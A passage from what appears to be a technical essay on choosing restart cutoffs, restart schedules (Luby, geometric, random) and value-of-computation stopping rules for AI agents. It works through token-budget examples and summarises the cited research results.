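The same method can include the option of giving up. If a solution is worth *W* tokens, let V(*b*) be the expected net gain from a budget of *b*. Then V(*b*) is the larger of zero and the best value over *t* of

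*W* × F(*t*) − E[min(*T*, *t*)] + S(*t*) × V(*b* − *t*).

If *W* is 100k, A is worth starting only when at least 60k is left. With 60k left, the expected gain is 70k − 56k = 14k.

Wu and van Beek, in *On Portfolios for Backtracking Search in the Presence of Deadlines*, used a more direct method for scheduling problems in a compiler. They divided a fixed time limit among three solvers run in sequence, and simulated the possible divisions on a small set of training problems. The simulation took about nine seconds for a ten-minute limit in one-second units. They then chose a division from the middle of the best-scoring region, so that a small error would not make the result much worse.

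Their single division, applied to every problem, did significantly better than restarting one solver, even when the restarts used the best cutoff for each problem. So under a tight cap, switching methods may be better than retrying the same one. For an agent, that could mean using a different model or prompt.

### Learning a cutoff from other tasks

A new task usually has no past runs of its own, so its cutoff has to come from other tasks. Pooling all their run lengths and applying the cost formula can indicate savings that do not exist, as the example of easy and hard tasks showed. It can also produce a cutoff that makes some tasks impossible.

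Wu and van Beek's *On Universal Restart Strategies for Backtracking Search* illustrates this with a family of invented tasks. In a version with six tasks, each run has a one-in-eight chance of being short and otherwise takes a million steps. A short run takes 1 step on the first task, 10 on the second, 100 on the third, and so on up to 100,000. When data from all six tasks are pooled, a cutoff of one step looks best, at an expected 48 steps per solution. But with that cutoff, five of the six tasks never finish. The pooled calculation treats each restart as if it drew a new task, and this error would remain even with enough data to know the distributions exactly.

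The correct method is to calculate the total usage under a cutoff for each task separately and then average the totals. Suppose half of the tasks behave like A and half like B. A cutoff of 20k uses 200k on tasks like A and 40k on tasks like B, an average of 120k. A cutoff of 60k uses 80k on both.

A restart schedule can do slightly better, because a failed run now provides information. If the first run is unfinished at 20k, the chance that the task is like A rises from 50% to 64%. Stopping the first run at 20k and all later ones at 60k takes 76k on average. Knowing the kind of task in advance would reduce the average to 60k.

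The best schedule is hard to find when there are many tasks and possible cutoffs. *Combining Multiple Heuristics Online* (Streeter, Golovin and Smith, 2007) uses a greedy rule that adds, at each stage, the run expected to solve the most remaining tasks per unit of time. In the example, the greedy schedule begins with cutoffs of 20k, 20k, 60k, 20k and 60k, and takes about 77k. The paper proves that a greedy schedule never takes more than four times as much as the best schedule, and that guaranteeing a smaller factor is NP-hard.

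The proof compares how fast the greedy schedule and the best schedule solve tasks. Suppose *R* tasks remain when the greedy schedule adds a run of length *d*, and this run solves *r* tasks per unit of time. At most *R* tasks are waiting during the run, so it adds at most *R* × *d* to the total waiting time. Since *r* is the highest rate available, even the best schedule needs at least *R*/(2*r*) units of time to bring the number of unsolved tasks down to *R*/2.

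If the number of tasks the best schedule has left is plotted against time, the area under the curve is the sum of the tasks' completion times. For each greedy run, a rectangle of width *R*/(2*r*) and height *r* × *d*/2 fits under the curve, and the rectangles can be stacked there without overlapping. Each has an area of *R* × *d*/4, so the best schedule's sum is at least a quarter of the greedy schedule's.

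*New Techniques for Algorithm Portfolio Design* (Streeter and Smith, 2012) also describes how to learn greedy schedules while the work goes on. The learner spends extra time on a small, random share of problems to collect run lengths. It can also keep separate schedules for problems with different labels, such as "large" or "structured". Over a long enough sequence of problems, its average solving time on each labelled group is at most about four times that of the best schedule for the group. An operator could label tasks by programming language or codebase size. *Greedy Restart Schedules* (Schäpermeier, 2025) proposes greedy schedules as a baseline for numerical optimization, where different solvers do best on different problems.

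### How much data a cutoff needs

Streeter and colleagues also give a bound on the number of training tasks. For the simple case of choosing among *N* candidate cutoffs, their argument shows that

*m* ≥ ½ × (*c*/*e*)² × ln(2*N*/*δ*)

tasks are enough. Here *c* is the most that any task can cost, *e* is the acceptable error in the average cost, and *δ* is the chance that the estimate for some cutoff is off by more than *e*. With a cap of 75k, 75 candidate cutoffs, an error of 7.5k and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the answer is about 400 tasks. Halving the error takes four times as many. Adding more candidates makes little difference, because *N* appears only inside the logarithm.

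This is a worst-case bound, and fewer tasks may be enough. But a schedule can perform much better on its training tasks than on new ones. Streeter and colleagues built schedules from the results of six planning programs on 110 competition problems, and tested each schedule on a problem they had left out when building it. All averages count each unsolved problem as taking 30 minutes, the time limit.

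| | Average on training problems | Average on left-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy schedule that pauses and resumes programs | 358 s | 407 s |
| Greedy schedule that discards work at each switch | 476 s | 586 s |
| Best single program | 507 s | 507 s |

The second schedule is the closest to a cold restart. It appeared to save time on the training problems, but on left-out problems it was slower than the best single program. It did solve 95 problems, compared with the single program's 83.

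A cutoff chosen from repeated runs of a single task is similarly unreliable when there are only a few runs. In the sample of ten runs used earlier for the Kaplan–Meier estimate, the cost formula gives 63k for a cutoff of 20k, 75k for 40k and 79k for 70k, so 20k appears best. But if just one of the two runs that succeeded at 20k had taken until 40k, the estimate for the 20k cutoff would rise to 95k and 40k would appear best.

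When estimates are uncertain, choosing the lowest one also favors cutoffs that looked good by luck. With five past runs of A, there is about a 10% chance that early successes will make a 20k cutoff look better than a 60k one. That mistake raises actual usage from 80k to 200k. With twenty past runs, the chance falls to about 1%.

Some errors in choosing a cutoff matter much less than others. *Exploiting Heavy Tails in Training Times of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2007) calculated a cutoff for training a small neural network. Restarting after 418 passes through the data gave an expected total of 547 passes, about 40% less than without restarts, and many other cutoffs also saved time. The choice matters more for Agent A. A cutoff of 61k gives a total only slightly higher than one of 60k, but a cutoff of 59k misses the later successes and raises the total to 551k. When the data leave the best cutoff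 uncertain, one that is somewhat too long is safer than one that is too short.

Past runs also provide no data on lengths beyond their limits. If the operator had stopped every past run of A at 50k, the records would contain only the successes at 20k, and the formula would give the worse cutoff. *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms* (2013) warns that results can depend on the time limit of the test runs, and suggests calculating the best cutoff afterwards from the recorded run lengths. For an agent, that means letting at least some runs continue well past the current cutoff.

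## Restart schedules when run lengths are unknown

Choosing a cutoff requires data from past runs, and someone who gives an agent a new kind of work has none. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman's 1993 paper on the best fixed cutoff also gives a restart schedule for this case. The schedule works for any distribution of run lengths and takes at most a logarithmic factor longer than the best cutoff would. This guarantee depends on assumptions that often don't hold for AI agents.

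### The Luby sequence

The cutoffs are a chosen unit, such as 20k tokens, multiplied by the numbers

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, …

To build the sequence, start with a 1, then keep writing out the whole list a second time and adding the next power of two. The next eight numbers are therefore the first seven again, followed by an 8. As a formula, the *i*th number is

- 2^(*k*−1), if *i* = 2^*k* − 1,
- the same as number *i* − 2^(*k*−1) + 1, if 2^(*k*−1) ≤ *i* < 2^*k* − 1.

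Ashur and Har-Peled describe an easier way to produce the sequence. They count 1, 2, 3 and so on, and at each number write down every power of two that divides it, smallest first.

The schedule divides the time about equally among all the cutoffs that might be right. The first 15 runs are eight of 1 unit, four of 2 units, two of 4 and one of 8, so each length gets 8 units in total.

### Why the cost is only a logarithmic factor

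Suppose a run succeeds within *t* units with probability *p*. For a cutoff of *t*, the rougher formula from the previous section estimates the total across all runs as *t*/*p* units. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (Scaman, 2023) shows that the lowest value of *t*/*p* is at most twice the best possible total, so it is a fair target.

Rounding *t* up to a power of two at most doubles it. On average, a success takes at most 1/*p* runs with this cutoff or a longer one. By the time the sequence has included *n* such runs, those with a cutoff of exactly *t* have used at most about *n·t* units, and the runs at each of the other cutoffs have used about as much. The longest cutoff so far is at most about *n·t*, so there are roughly log₂(*n·t*) different cutoffs. The total is therefore about *n·t* × log₂(*n·t*), or (*t*/*p*) × log₂(*t*/*p*)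 when *n* is 1/*p*. The number of runs needed is random, but the chance of needing many more than 1/*p* falls exponentially, so the average total has the same form.

If ℓ is the expected total under the best cutoff, measured in units, the 1993 bound is

192 × ℓ × (log₂ ℓ + 5).

The constant is far too large for the bound to be useful in planning. For agent B with a unit of 20k tokens, ℓ is 2 and the bound is 46 million tokens, while the actual figure, worked out below, is about 43k.

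No schedule can avoid the logarithmic factor for every distribution. Suppose one agent always succeeds at 8 units, a second succeeds at 4 units half of the time, a third at 2 units a quarter of the time, and a fourth at 1 unit an eighth of the time. A run that doesn't succeed at that point never will. With the best cutoff, each agent takes 8 units on average. To have a fair chance of success with all four, a schedule needs one run of at least 8 units, two of at least 4, four of at least 2 and eight of at least 1. The smallest total that meets these requirements is 20 units, from runs of 8, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Replacing 8 with a larger ℓ gives a total of ℓ × (1 + ½ log₂ ℓ), which grows faster than ℓ. The 1993 paper proves that every fixed schedule takes at least ℓ × log₂ ℓ / 8 for some distribution whose best total is ℓ.

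### What a badly chosen unit costs

With a unit of 20k, each of B's early runs has an even chance of success at the 20k mark. The first run uses 20k. The second is needed half of the time, so it adds 10k on average. The third is needed a quarter of the time and uses 30k on average with its cutoff of 40k, so it adds 7.5k. Adding the later runs in the same way gives a total of about 43k, just above the 40k average for the best cutoff.

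A does worse with the same unit because it has a good chance of succeeding only when the cutoff is 60k tokens or more. The first such cutoff is 80k, in the seventh run. About half the time, all six earlier runs fail, using 160k tokens in total.

| Schedule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed cutoff | 80k | 40k |
| Luby, unit of 60k | 82k | 89k |
| Luby, unit of 20k | 180k | 43k |
| Luby, unit of 1k | 522k | 329k |

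With a unit of 1k tokens, the first cutoff above 20k comes in run 63. The 62 runs before it use 160k tokens and cannot succeed. For A, the first cutoff above 60k comes in run 127. The logarithmic guarantee still holds, but ℓ is now 40 or 80 units instead of 2 or 4. As with a fixed cutoff, a unit that is somewhat too long does less harm than one that is far too short.

*Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) gives a simpler sequence, 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 8 and so on, in which the *n*th number is the largest power of two that divides *n*. It reaches long cutoffs sooner. With a unit of 20k, A takes 152k and B takes 50k.

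### Geometric schedules

A geometric schedule multiplies the cutoff by a constant *r* after every failed run. With doubling, a small unit matters much less because the cutoffs soon reach a useful length. A takes 147k with a unit of 20k and 154k with a unit of 1k. B takes 71k with a unit of 20k and 118k with a unit of 1k.

A geometric schedule is risky because its cutoffs keep growing even when short runs are best. Wu and van Beek prove that it can be worse than the best cutoff by any factor. Suppose a run succeeds in its first unit or never, and fails with probability 1/*r*. Run *k* then happens with probability 1/*r*^(*k*−1) and, if it fails, uses *r*^(*k*−1) units. Every run adds about the same amount to the expected number of units used, so that number is infinite.

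Doubling the cutoff after each failed run makes the expected total infinite whenever half or more of all runs would never succeed, which is common for agents on hard tasks. For an agent that solves a task in 20k tokens 40% of the time and otherwise never does, the best cutoff uses 50k tokens on average and the Luby sequence uses 57k, but doubling has an infinite expected total. A growth factor of 1.1 would keep the expected total finite as long as more than about 9% of runs eventually succeed.

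Scaman shows how to set the growth factor when someone can guess the success rate. Let Q be the length by which a share *q* of runs have succeeded. Multiplying the cutoff by 1/(1 − *q*/2) after each failed run keeps the expected total below 4 × Q/*q*. The cutoffs shorter than Q add up to at most 2 × Q/*q*. Once the cutoffs reach Q, the chance of another failure falls faster than the cutoffs grow, so the later runs add at most another 2 × Q/*q* to the expected total. For *q* = 0.5, the factor is 4/3 and the expected total is at most eight times the median run length.

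Scaman also mixes schedules by choosing at random which one supplies the next cutoff. If one schedule receives a share *s* of the time, the expected total time is at most that schedule's own total divided by *s*. When every run has the same length, one of these mixtures takes at most 23 times as long as necessary, whereas the Luby bound grows with the logarithm of that length. The lower bound still holds because it concerns guarantees based on ℓ alone.

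### How the schedules perform on real problems

Wu and van Beek tested both kinds of restart schedule on a compiler's scheduling problems. They ran a randomized solver 1,000 times on each of 6,377 hard problems, used 927 of the problems to choose the unit and growth factor, and tested the resulting schedules on the other 5,450. They compared the schedules with the best cutoff for each problem, which nobody would know in practice.

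With default settings, the Luby sequence took about 14 times as long as these best cutoffs, and a geometric schedule took nearly 4 times as long. After tuning, the Luby sequence took 13% to 66% longer than the best cutoffs, and the geometric schedule 6% to 56% longer. The unit was the most important setting, but a schedule was still useful when its unit was off by a factor of ten or even a hundred. The exact ratios depend on an assumed heavy-tailed distribution, which Wu and van Beek used to fill in the longer run lengths because the solver had stopped every run at ten minutes.

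A second experiment avoided this difficulty by counting the problems left unsolved after ten minutes. With the version of the solver that checked most thoroughly at each step, the default Luby sequence left 187 unsolved, compared with 85 without restarts. Tuning the unit brought the number back to 85, so restarts still gave no benefit. With the version that checked least, even the default sequence helped, leaving 124 unsolved instead of 193.

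So even a small sample of past tasks is worth using to set the unit.

### Random cutoffs and paused runs

Ashur and Har-Peled proposed an alternative in 2025 that needs no list. Before each run, their method draws a whole number *t* with probability 6/(π²*t*²) and uses *t* units as the cutoff. About 61% of the cutoffs are 1 unit, 15% are 2 units and 7% are 3 units. The chance of drawing a cutoff of at least *t* is roughly 0.6/*t*, which makes long cutoffs about as rare as in the Luby sequence. Several machines can draw their own cutoffs without sharing a counter.

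The guarantee is slightly weaker. If a run succeeds within *t* units with probability *p*, each draw succeeds with probability at least about 0.6 × *p*/*t*, so about 1.6 × *t*/*p* runs are enough on average. But the average cutoff is infinite, because the very rare long draws are so long. Ashur and Har-Peled therefore prove the logarithmic bound only for the case where no extreme cutoff turns up, which is very likely. For A and B, some of whose runs never succeed, the expected total is infinite. An upper limit on the cutoff makes it finite, provided the agent can succeed within that limit.

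Pausing runs instead of discarding them can save work. Ashur and Har-Peled describe a method they call wide search, which advances many runs at once, with run *i* going at 1/*i* the speed of the first. When the first run has used *t* units, the second has used *t*/2 and the third *t*/3. All the runs together have then used about *t* × ln *t* units, and for every length *s* up to *t*, about *t*/*s* runs have reached it.

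Another version follows the Luby sequence but keeps a limited number of paused runs. When the next run in the sequence is long, it resumes a paused one if possible. Pausing improves on restarting by at most a constant factor, because instead of extending a run of length *t*, one can start a new run with a cutoff of 2*t*. The lengths double each time, so the last run accounts for most of the total running time.

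Agents are easy to pause between steps. The program already sends the model the whole history at every step, so it only has to save that history and the state of the files. But if the provider drops the history from its cache during the pause, the next step costs much more.

### Tests in motion planning

Amato, Ashur and Har-Peled (2025) tested these schedules in *Faster Sampling-Based Motion Planning via Restarts*, using programs that plan a robot's movements by sampling random positions. The unit was one second, and each attempt could last up to 3,000 seconds. The baseline ran independent copies of the program on all available processor threads and stopped when one succeeded, so it had the same computing power as the schedules. The table gives average times for successful attempts.

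| Problem | Threads | Independent copies | Luby | Random cutoffs | Wide search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block through a hole in a wall | 12 | 117 s | 15 s | 18 s | 25 s |
| Robot arm reaching into a shelf | 96 | 155 s | 58 s | 65 s | 116 s |
| Object entering a narrow trap | 96 | 1,527 s, 36% solved | 315 s | 276 s | 788 s, 68% solved |
| Maze | 12 | 125 s | 319 s | 247 s | 165 s |

On a single thread, the plain program solved the robot-arm problem in 7 of 100 attempts. With restarts on the Luby sequence, it solved the problem in 37, and in 45 with paused runs. On 96 threads, Amato and colleagues also tried fixed cutoffs of 2, 3, 5 and 10 seconds. The best cutoff took 48 seconds on average, and the Luby sequence took about a fifth longer.

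Restarts fail on the maze because run lengths there vary little. None of the 100 baseline attempts on 12 threads finished in under 85 seconds, so runs stopped at the short cutoffs were wasted. Short cutoffs also waste runs when an agent has to read a lot of code before it can fix anything. Wide search did badly on the trap, probably because the machine could not handle so many paused programs.

Amato and colleagues recommend leaving one thread for an uninterrupted run and using the others for restarts. For an agent, splitting the tokens equally between one long run and a restart schedule would use at most about twice the expected total tokens of the better strategy alone.

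### Where agents break the assumptions

Without a reliable check, the schedule only limits the time to the first finished answer, right or wrong, and short cutoffs can make that answer more likely to be wrong. Suppose 20% of A's runs submit a wrong answer within 20k tokens, and the check accepts a quarter of them. With a cutoff of 20k, 10% of runs give a correct answer and 5% give a wrong one that passes, so only two thirds of accepted answers are correct. With a cutoff of 60k, 70% of runs give a correct answer and 5% still give a wrong one that passes, so 93% of accepted answers are correct. If the check is perfect, the guarantee still holds, with *T* as the time to a correct answer. Wrong answers then save tokens, because those runs end before their cutoff.

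Fresh runs may also repeat the same mistake, since they share a model, a prompt and a task. They can still be statistically independent if the model samples new text each time, in which case a shared weakness means a low chance of success per run. The logarithmic factor still holds, but the best total that it multiplies may be enormous. If the chance of success is zero, every schedule runs forever and the guarantee is useless. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, a model that had failed all five of its runs on each of four software issues succeeded in only one of 20 further runs, even with twice as many calls. A fault that affects several runs at once, such as a change at the provider, does make runs dependent. The bound can then fail, because its proof multiplies the failure probabilities of separate runs.

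Restarting also has overhead, as Graduate Descent points out, though Ashur and Har-Peled assume it has none. If each run needs *s* tokens of set-up on top of its cutoff, and the unit is *u* tokens, the bound grows by a factor of at most 1 + *s*/*u*. This increase is harmless if the unit is larger than the set-up, but serious if it is much smaller. With 5k of set-up and a unit of 20k, B needs two runs on average, so its expected total rises from 43k to 53k. With a unit of 1k, it needs about 107 runs, and the total rises from 329k to about 866k.

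The guarantee doesn't hold under a finite budget, because the bound is on the expected total for someone who can always start another run, not on the chance of success before the budget runs out. With a cap of 75k and a unit of 20k, the Luby sequence allows two runs of 20k and one of 35k. This gives A the 27% chance calculated earlier, compared with 70% for an uninterrupted run. The same three runs give B an 87.5% chance, the highest B can achieve.

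### The one test on language-model agents

*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* appears to be the only work from 2025 or 2026 that applies these schedules to language-model agents. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek's V4 Flash, each made five runs on seven issues from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A program outside the run tested the code after every action and recorded when it first passed. The paper then replayed draws from these recorded runs to estimate how often each schedule would succeed within a total of 30 model calls.

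| | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One uninterrupted run | 83% | 69% |
| Luby, depending on the settings | 46% to 67% | 0% |
| Best geometric schedule | 85% | 23% |

The DeepSeek model never succeeded in fewer than 11 calls, and none of the Luby schedules included a run that long. With a unit of one call, for example, the first 14 runs use 24 of the 30 calls, which leaves 6 for the next run. The Luna model usually succeeded within about ten calls, but the Luby schedules still cut off too many of its runs.

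These are only seven issues from one codebase, and a budget of 30 calls leaves little room for any restart schedule. With a much larger budget, the Luby sequence would eventually have reached cutoffs long enough for the DeepSeek model. But the same budget would have allowed several uninterrupted runs of 30 calls, each with a 69% chance of success on average.

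## Working out what another step is worth

A fixed cutoff stops two unfinished runs at the same point, even if one has found the bug and the other is still searching. A better rule would take into account what each run has produced. The theory behind such a rule comes from research on *metareasoning*, or reasoning about how much to reason. It compares the time and computation the next step would take with how much that step is likely to improve the final decision.

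### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out the basic formula around 1990. They distinguish a computation, which changes only what the decision-maker believes, from an action, which has consequences in the world. Running a test is a computation, and submitting a patch is an action. Let *b* stand for the present beliefs, *b*′ for the beliefs after computation *c*, and U(*a* | *b*) for the expected worth of action *a* given beliefs *b*. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the *value of computation* as

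VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[max over *a* of U(*a* | *b*′)] − max over *a* of U(*a* | *b*) − cost(*c*).

The gain from a computation is the worth of the best action after it, averaged over its possible results, minus the worth of the best action now. The computation's net value is that gain minus the value of the time and compute it uses. If no result could change which action is best, the gain is zero and the computation is a net loss. For example, an agent should skip a test if it will submit the same patch whether or not the test passes.

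Editing code changes the work as well as beliefs about it, but the same comparison applies. The value of an edit is the expected worth of handing in the work afterwards, minus the worth of handing it in now, minus the value of the resources the edit uses.

### Stopping as one of the actions

The formula covers one computation. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, extended it to a whole sequence by treating deliberation as a decision process of its own. A state in this process is the list of results so far. In each state, the decision-maker can carry out another computation, which costs *c* and adds its result to the list, or stop, which pays the expected worth of the action that looks best at that point. If a plan carries out *N* computations, its value is

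E[worth of the action chosen] − *c* × E[*N*].

One of their examples can be worked through by hand once we assign token amounts to a solution and to practice. Suppose an agent has one last attempt at a task and can use either of two methods. Method 1 succeeds half the time. Method 2 succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. A solution is worth 100k tokens. Before choosing, the agent can try method 2 on practice problems, each of which uses 500 tokens.

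Each practice success doubles the odds that method 2 has the higher rate, and each failure halves them, so only the number of successes minus the number of failures affects the odds.

| Successes minus failures | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated success rate of method 2 | 40% | 44.4% | 50% | 55.6% | 60% |

At the start, both methods are worth 50k. After one trial, the agent will either use method 2, worth 55.6k, or fall back on method 1, worth 50k. The average is 52.8k, so the first trial adds 2.8k, or 2.3k after subtracting its cost of 0.5k.

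The next table compares plans that stop when successes and failures differ by a set number.

| Stop at a difference of | Average number of trials | Worth of the final choice | Net of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no trials) | 0 | 50.0k | 50.0k |
| 1 | 1 | 52.8k | 52.3k |
| 2 | 3.6 | 55.0k | 53.2k |
| 3 | 7 | 56.5k | 53.0k |

The best plan is to continue until the difference is 2, which takes 3.6 trials on average. After two trials, there is a 4/9 chance that the record is level again and the agent is back where it started, so E[*N*] = 2 + (4/9) × E[*N*].

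### How long deliberation can last

Hay and colleagues prove a general limit on the average number of computations. The best plan is at least as good as stopping immediately, and it cannot gain more than perfect information would. The expected cost of its computations therefore cannot exceed the value of perfect information, which gives

E[*N*] ≤ (value of perfect information) / *c*.

In the example, practice can reveal at most method 2's true success rate. An agent that knew this rate would succeed 58.3% of the time on average, instead of 50%, so knowing it is worth 8.3k tokens. Each trial uses 500 tokens, so a sensible plan averages no more than 17 trials.

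A single case can go on for longer. If successes and failures keep alternating, the agent may have used 9k tokens on 18 trials and still have as many successes as failures. It should continue, even though it has used more tokens than perfect information was worth, because it can't recover those tokens and its position is the same as at the start. But the probability of this is only about 0.07%.

Other starting beliefs do set a firm limit on the number of trials. If method 2's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, then by a formula in Hay and colleagues, the agent should never run more than 47 trials at this price. Each result moves the estimate less than the one before, until no single result can move it enough to justify the trial.

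### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

Finding the best plan requires calculating the value of every state the process might reach, which is rarely practical. A common shortcut is to continue only if one more computation, followed by an immediate decision, would improve that decision enough to justify running it.

This rule goes wrong in the example after one practice success. The agent now favors method 2, worth 55.6k. Another success would confirm that choice, and a failure would only make the methods equal in value, so no single result can make the agent better off by switching. The one-step value of another trial is therefore zero minus 500 tokens, and an agent following the rule stops.

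Two failures in a row would change the choice. They have a probability of 2/9 and would lower the estimate for method 2 to 44.4%, so switching to method 1 would gain 5.6k tokens. Multiplied by that probability, the expected gain is 1,235 tokens. The second trial is necessary only if the first one fails, so the trials use 722 tokens on average and the plan's net gain is about 510. The one-step rule loses about 900 tokens over the whole problem, the difference between 53.2k and 52.3k.

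The one-step rule errs only by stopping too early. If doing one more computation and then stopping is better than stopping now, the best plan also continues. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of Ferguson's textbook, therefore suggests using the one-step rule until its condition for stopping is met, and only then looking two steps ahead.

Looking further ahead can also take little computation if you consider only a few later moments. Suppose the reward is 1 for stopping now, 0 for stopping after one step and 2 for stopping after two. The one-step rule stops now, for a reward of 1. You can get the reward of 2 by comparing the present reward with the expected reward at every fixed later time. The safe version of the hazard rule kept agent A going past 20k in the same way.

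But comparing stopping now with stopping at fixed later times can miss plans that depend on what happens along the way. In one of Ferguson's examples, a statistician estimates an average count and pays for each observation. Making no observations looks best whether the statistician checks one step ahead, two steps ahead or every fixed later time. A better plan is to make one observation, then continue to the 41st if the first result makes more data worthwhile.

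*Learning to select computations*, by Callaway, Gul and colleagues, compares the one-step rule with the best plan on problems where the decision-maker can run up to 24 simulations before choosing among two to five options. The best plan earned 0.660 on average and the one-step rule earned 0.60. Always using every simulation earned only 0.20, so on these problems thinking too long was much worse than stopping too soon.

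Their own method estimates the value of a computation as a weighted mix of its one-step value and the value of perfect information, minus a multiple of the cost. The true value usually lies between these two estimates, and training on simulated problems sets the weights. The method earned 0.654. In a simpler problem about when to stop gathering evidence, it did 20% better than the one-step rule on average. When the cost of computation was high, the best fit gave all the weight to the one-step value, because there was seldom a second computation to plan for.

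### When one step is enough

The one-step rule is optimal if, once it favors stopping, it would favor stopping at every later step, whatever happens. Ferguson calls such problems monotone. To see why the rule is optimal, suppose the number of steps has a fixed limit. When only one step remains, the one-step comparison is exact. If it favors stopping there, the value of that position is the reward for stopping. The comparison one step earlier then uses the correct value, so it is exact too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step back to the present.

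If each improvement is likely to be smaller than the last and time never becomes less valuable, a step that isn't worth taking now won't be worth taking later, and the problem is called monotone. This is often true of polishing a finished report, but often not of debugging, where an agent may have to reproduce a fault, trace it and edit several files before any test passes. A one-step rule would stop the work after the first of these steps.

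### Work that is worth something unfinished

A patch that fails its tests is usually worth nothing, even if it nearly passes, but a report or a trained model can be useful while it still has room to improve. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) call work toward a single fixed result *goal-directed* and work whose value grows as it continues *utility-directed*.

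If the growth is predictable, one can choose the stopping time in advance. Suppose the quality after time *t* is 1 − e^(−*kt*) and each unit of time costs *c*. Quality then grows at a rate of *k*e^(−*kt*), and the work should stop when this rate has fallen to *c*, at

*t*\* = ln(*k*/*c*) / *k*.

With *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.04, the ideal time is 9.2 seconds and the net value is 0.23. Doubling *c*, the value lost per second, cuts the ideal time to 2.2 seconds and the net value to 0.02.

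Real progress is seldom so regular. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) deals with programs that can stop at any time and return their best result so far. A *performance profile* gives the probability of each level of quality after a given running time, based on past runs. A dynamic profile, Pr(*q*′ | *q*, Δ*t*), gives the probability of reaching quality *q*′ after a further time Δ*t* when the current quality is *q*. Its forecasts can therefore differ for two runs that have lasted equally long but reached different quality.

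Let U(*q*, *t*) be the worth of a result of quality *q* at time *t*, after subtracting the cost of time. The value of a run in that position is the larger of

- U(*q*, *t*), for stopping,
- the sum over *q*′ of Pr(*q*′ | *q*, Δ*t*) × V(*q*′, *t* + Δ*t*), for continuing.

As with a hard cap, the calculation starts at the last possible moment and works backwards. With 20 quality levels and 100 time steps, it takes about 40,000 operations. It produces a table of the right decision for every quality level and time step, so checking a run only requires looking up an entry.

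Suppose a rough report is worth 40k tokens to its owner, a good one 60k and an excellent one 120k. Each further step uses 10k tokens. A step turns a rough report into a good one with probability 0.4 and a good one into an excellent one with probability 0.3. Otherwise the report stays as it is.

| Steps left | Rough: hand in | Rough: continue | Good: hand in | Good: continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
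| 1 | 40k | 38k | 60k | 68k |
| 2 | 40k | 41.2k | 60k | 73.6k |
| 3 | 40k | 44.2k | 60k | 77.5k |

A good report is always worth another step. A rough one is worth another step only if at least two steps remain, because most of the gain comes from the chance of later improving a good report to an excellent one. An agent following the one-step rule would hand in every rough report immediately, because a 0.4 chance of gaining 20k is worth 8k on average, less than the 10k the step uses.

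The method depends on a measure of quality that is visible during the run. Hansen and Zilberstein point out that quality can be hard to measure even for a well-defined problem, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. The program can compute the length of its current tour but has no shortest possible length to compare it with. A tour of 250 might be optimal for one set of cities and poor for another. An agent training a model has the same difficulty, because an accuracy of 80% may be close to the limit on one dataset and far below it on another. The profile also assumes that only the present quality matters. A score that has not moved for ten steps is probably less likely to improve than an equal score reached a moment ago, and the profile would need to include that history.

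### Keeping the best of several runs

When work is scored, the owner can also make several separate runs and keep the best result. The runs might use different models or prompts, with different costs and different spreads of scores. In 1979, the economist Martin Weitzman solved the problem of which to try first and when to stop.

Consider one possible run that costs *c* and produces a result of uncertain worth *X*. If the owner already has a result worth *z*, the run improves on it by the larger of *X* − *z* and zero. The *reservation value* of the run is the *z* at which the expected improvement equals the cost:

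E[max(*X* − *z*, 0)] = *c*.

A run is worth its cost only if the best result so far is worth less than the run's reservation value, *z*. For several independent runs, Weitzman's rule is to try them in order of reservation value, highest first, and to stop once the best result so far is worth more than the reservation value of every remaining run.

Suppose a steady method gives a result worth 50k or 70k with equal probability and costs 5k per run. Its reservation value *z* satisfies ½ × (70k − *z*) = 5k, so *z* = 60k. A risky method costs 10k and gives a result worth 150k with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Its reservation value satisfies 0.2 × (150k − *z*) = 10k, so *z* = 100k.

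| Plan, with one run of each method available | Expected net worth |
|---|---|
| Risky only | 20k |
| Steady only | 55k |
| Steady first, then risky | 63k |
| Risky first, then steady if it fails | 64k |

The risky method should go first even though it is much worse on its own. If it succeeds, the owner can skip the steady run, and if it fails, the steady run is still available.

No other plan can do better on average than Weitzman's rule. To see why, imagine an investor who pays for each run and, if the owner keeps its result, takes any part of its worth above the run's reservation value, *z*. By the definition of *z*, the investor breaks even on average if the owner keeps every result worth more than *z*, and loses money otherwise. The owner gets the runs for free but receives at most *X* or *z* from each, whichever is smaller. So the owner and investor together cannot expect more than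 the average of the largest such amount across all the runs. Weitzman's rule reaches this limit because it stops as soon as a result exceeds its own reservation value, which lets the investor break even on average, and it leaves the owner with the largest such amount. In the example, the limit is 0.2 × 100k + 0.8 × 55k = 64k.

If the owner can repeat the same method indefinitely, every run has the same reservation value, and the rule is to continue until a result exceeds it. With the steady method, the owner would reject a result worth 50k and accept one worth 70k.

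The rule needs known and independent distributions. On a new task, a poor first result may mean that the task is hard, which lowers the prospects of all the other runs. The rule also assumes that nobody can use a result without first doing the run. This holds for new runs but not for checks on finished answers, because an agent can submit an answer it hasn't checked. Hay and colleagues give an example where this matters. One option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and another is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probabilities, and each check subtracts 0.2 from the value obtained. If there is no useful fallback, the agent should check the first option first. If the fallback is worth 1, it should check the second option first, so no ranking that scores each option separately can give the right order in both cases.

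### Training a language model to think less

De Sabbata and colleagues used the value of computation to train language models in 2024. Before answering a question, the models wrote out their reasoning. The reward for a piece of reasoning *z*, given a question *x* with the correct answer *y*, was

log P(*y* | *z*, *x*) − log P(*y* | *x*) − *γ* × log(length of *z*).

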